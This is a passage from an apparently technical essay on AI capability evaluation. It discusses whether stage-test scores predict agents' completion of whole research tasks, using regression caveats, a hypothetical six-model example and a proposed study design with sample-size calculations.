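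Some other researchers have found one factor, and others have found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in which models researchers test and to small sets of benchmarks that cover only some abilities. A strong general factor doesn't mean that a model can do everything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities a person has.

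Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but predictions for a new kind of whole task would be safer in the deep world, where a better model should do better even on a task that no developer has worked on. In the contingent world, it might do no better on such a task. Epoch AI takes the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

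### Few models, training on the parts and saturated tests

Regressions across models usually include few models. A correlation of 0.9 across ten independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. Real models aren't independent, because one company's releases share data and training methods, and competitors copy each other's advances. Ten models from three companies may provide little more information than three or four unrelated ones.

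Training can also change how part scores relate to success on the whole task. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for certain benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. If a developer trained a model on the stage tests after the regression was fitted, the regression would predict too much success on the whole task. Other training can make a regression predict too little success. Yu and colleagues' training improved a model's answers to combined questions but barely changed its knowledge of the separate facts, so a regression on the fact scores would have missed the improvement.

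When scores on a benchmark are close to 0% or 100%, models with very different abilities score almost the same. A regression then has to predict large differences on the whole task from tiny differences on the parts. In AgentCoMa, for example, part scores predicted whole-task scores much less well among the models that did best on the parts.

The hardest case to predict is a task that no model has completed. Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks on a new benchmark. Its true success rate could easily be 1% or 0.1%. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model at 1% needs another $4.6/\alpha_b$ units of ability to reach 50%, and a model at 0.1% needs $6.9/\alpha_b$. They estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year. If $\alpha_b$ is 5, reaching 50% would take 1.7 years in the first case and 2.5 in the second. But the true rate could be far lower than 0.1%, and $\alpha_b$ can't be estimated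 when every score is zero. Ho and colleagues say that, for this reason, their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are much less certain and probably too high.

### A correlation of 0.9 with no finished tasks

Suppose six models each attempt 50 research tasks. Each task has ten stages and also requires that the conclusion follow from the results. The stage tests cover only the ten stages.

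| Model | Average stage-test score | Partial score on the whole task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| B | 58% | 41% | 0 |
| C | 62% | 36% | 0 |
| D | 70% | 52% | 0 |
| E | 75% | 44% | 0 |
| F | 84% | 60% | 0 |

The stage-test scores and partial scores correlate at 0.90, so anyone who wanted the model with the most useful partial work could safely pick F. If F passes each stage 84% of the time, the product rule predicts that it will complete about nine tasks out of 50. But no model completes any task, because every model draws an unjustified conclusion in every run.

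A straight line fitted to the two score columns predicts that a model with perfect stage scores would earn a partial score of about 70%. It can't predict when a model will complete its first task, because all six models have the same value in the last column.

PaperBenchX has a milder version of this problem. Its partial scores largely predict its full reproduction rates, but they don't show what it would take to reproduce the 71 papers that no configuration fully reproduced.

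### A study that would test composition

To test composition directly, researchers would have to give the same systems the same tasks both in parts and as a whole. The fly study did this, but with only one pipeline and three runs per condition. A larger study could use four conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Each stage alone, with correct inputs | Pass rates for the product rule |
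| Whole task, using the agent's own results | Full completion rate |
| Whole task, with a correct result supplied after one stage | How much that stage's errors matter |
| Whole task, with the agent's own result handed back after one stage | Whether the interruption itself changes the outcome |

The third condition is correct-input substitution while the agent is still working, so that it can adapt to the better result. The fourth is a control for the third, in which the agent is paused and given its own result in a tidy file. The pause and the tidy file could help by themselves, and without the control, researchers would wrongly attribute that benefit to the corrected data.

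The tasks should be hard for the agents but not impossible. If a stage always fails, as body tracking did in the fly study, the result can't favour one rule over another. Researchers could run a short pilot to remove tasks that no agent completes, provided they then limit their conclusions to the kind of task that remains. People who haven't seen the part scores should judge the final results.

The agent software has to stay the same in every condition. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found gaps of 4% to 25% between scores for the same GPT model in two different agents. In February 2026, an upgrade to the agent software, environments and token limits in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* raised scores significantly. A change like that between the stage tests and the whole runs could make it look as if the stage scores don't combine to predict whole-task success.

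Before the whole-task runs start, the researchers should publish each system's predicted completion rate under the product rule, the weakest-part rule and a regression fitted to older systems, so that they can't pick whichever rule fits the results afterwards. They should also publish a prediction based only on a general measure of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the part scores predict completion no better than that measure does, they add nothing to it.

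Each stage and each whole task needs several runs, partly to estimate pass rates and partly to see whether failures fall on the same tasks. The number of tasks matters even more. Suppose one agent completes 8% of tasks and another completes 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 325$$

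tasks, where $p_1=0.08$, $p_2=0.15$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.115. With the 93 tasks in PaperBenchX, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in three. With AstaBench's 40 hard tasks, where four completions left such a wide interval, it is about one in six.

The figure of 325 assumes that the agents attempt different tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, and the stronger agent completes three-quarters of the tasks that the weaker one completes, about 175 are enough. Checking one agent against a fixed prediction takes a similar number. If the product rule predicts 8% and the true rate is 15%, about 165 tasks give an 80% chance of showing that the prediction is wrong. More tasks are needed if the part scores used in the prediction are uncertain.

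Repeating a task helps less than adding a new one, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If results on the same task correlate at 0.5, five runs give only as much information as $5/(1+4\times0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent runs. With five runs per task, each agent would need 195 tasks instead of 325, but 975 runs in total.

This study would take a long time to run on long research tasks. Qiushi Engine took an average of 9.7 hours per task on AstaBench, so a single pass through 325 such tasks would take about 3,150 hours, not counting any stage tests or substitutions. Using shorter tasks would take much less time, but the results might not apply to longer ones.
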